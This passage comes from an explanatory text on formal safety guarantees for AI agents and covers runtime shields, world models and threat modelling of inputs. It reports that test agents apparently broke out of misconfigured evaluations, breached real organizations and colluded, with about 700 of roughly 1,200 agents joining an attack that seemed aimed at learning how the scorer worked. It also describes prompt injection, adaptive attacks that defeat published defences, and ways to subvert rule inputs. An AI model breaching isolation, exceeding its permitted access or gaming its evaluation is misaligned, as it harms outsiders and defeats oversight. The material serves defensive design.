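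MENTOR also depends on language models in two places. Before the agent starts, one model translates the written manual into formal rules. Other models test and correct the translation, but Anand and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove it correct. While the agent runs, another model turns free text from the user and the tools into labels used in the rules. The environment in the game may choose any outcome, but the guarantee depends on this model labeling the outcome correctly.

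The main experiments measure how often agents follow a manual and do not measure how well they resist attacks. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five runs. On banking tasks, MENTOR raised the success rate of the small model Llama 3.1 from 0% to 76%. On a harder set of retail tasks, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 21% to 40%.

Other work checks whole records of tool calls after a run, which can reveal a violation but can't prevent it. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores the order of the calls with a fixed formula instead of a language-model judge. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal logic to recorded runs from two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which contains attacks hidden in the data that tools return.

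### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A language-model agent reads both instructions and data as text. Someone who controls a web page or sends an email can therefore include text that the agent may follow as if its user had written it. This is called prompt injection.

A designer might test a defence against a collection of known attacks and report how many it stops. This covers only a fixed set of environment strategies, all written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence, try many variations and keep the one that works. The unrestricted adversary in synthesis has this advantage by definition. The attacker also needs only one success, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if attempts take little effort.

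Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, broke all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

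These results concern defences that mostly rely on a model to recognize or resist hostile text. They don't undermine a fixed rule about tool calls, which holds even if an attacker controls everything the model proposes. But the attacker can still use any call the rules permit, and can try to change the facts the rules depend on. If a rule allows business-class flights only for urgent trips, and a language model decides from an email whether a trip is urgent, the sender may be able to get business class approved by making the trip sound urgent.

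If the designer models this by letting the environment choose the label "urgent" at any time, the rule gives no protection. It is better to take the fact from a source that the attacker can't write to. Agent-C does this for refunds by reading the original payment method from the shop's records, so nothing the customer writes can change it. But Agent-C records a customer's consent through a tool that the agent itself calls, so a rule that requires consent only ensures that the agent made this call. A misled agent could make it without the customer's approval.

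### Guarantees relative to a world model

A shield's guarantee holds relative to an abstraction of its environment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their approach requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

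The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers everything the model allows, including situations no tester thought of. The approach also puts the assumptions in writing, so other people can dispute them. When a company reports only test results, readers often have to guess what it assumed about the environment.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only if the model is accurate and the measurements fed into it are good enough. He doubts that anyone can build such models for the threats people worry about most, such as those that depend on human biology.

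A world model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. The water-tank shield, for example, works without a prediction of how much water will flow in the next second. But the drone example shows that as the designer adds possibilities to be safe, the shield allows fewer actions, until eventually no shield exists. Removing possibilities makes the shield realizable again, but it also makes the model more likely to be wrong.

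The approach is most convincing where the designer has built the relevant part of the world, such as the database behind a set of tools, and much weaker where the harm depends on how people react to what they read. MENTOR checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for agents that have to interact with people.

### Test environments that were not isolated

An assumption about something the designer built can also be false. AI companies test their agents' hacking abilities in closed environments and assume the agents can't reach real systems from there. In 2026, this assumption was false at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

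Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

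The system being tested can break an assumption of isolation, unlike an assumption about the wind. The section on vacuous guarantees described controllers that benefit from making an assumption fail, and these agents may have had a similar incentive. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A safety argument that assumed isolation could have been logically valid without covering either incident.

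"No connection leaves the test environment" is a safety property, so a monitor that sees all the traffic can report the first violation. In the OpenAI case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place didn't detect the failed assumption in time to prevent the damage. Because the agents exchanged messages, it would also have been wrong to model them as 1,200 independent agents. A designer who can't rule out such contact should treat the agents as a single party, like the coalitions in the section on environments with goals.

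### Four questions about each input

Before choosing a model of the environment, a designer can ask four questions about each input and each assumed barrier. The table gives the answers for some of the examples in this section.

| Input or barrier | Who sets it? | What could they gain from a breach? | Does a breach show? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind on a drone | Nobody | Nothing | Yes, at the next position reading | A crash |
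| Customer's message to a shop's agent | The customer | A refund or someone else's data | Only if the agent compares it with the shop's records | Lost money or privacy |
| Text on a web page | Anyone who can publish there | The use of the agent's tools | Often not until the agent has acted | Whatever the permitted calls can do |
| Isolation of a test environment | The testing team, but the agent may be able to change it | For the agent, a better result in the test | Only if someone monitors the traffic | Damage to outsiders |

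The first question covers everyone who can change an input, including people who don't normally provide it. If someone would gain from breaching the assumption, past frequencies are weak evidence that it will hold, because that person can cause the rare case on purpose. If a breach can't be observed, a runtime monitor can't help, so the guarantee has to hold without the assumption or rely on a different source of information. The harm from a breach also depends on whether anyone can undo it; for example, a shop can reverse a wrong refund more easily than it can recover leaked data.

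A single tool result often contains inputs that warrant different levels of trust. An order record might include a payment method that the shop's software stored and a delivery note that the customer typed. The designer may be able to trust the payment method but should treat the note as untrusted, like text from a web page.
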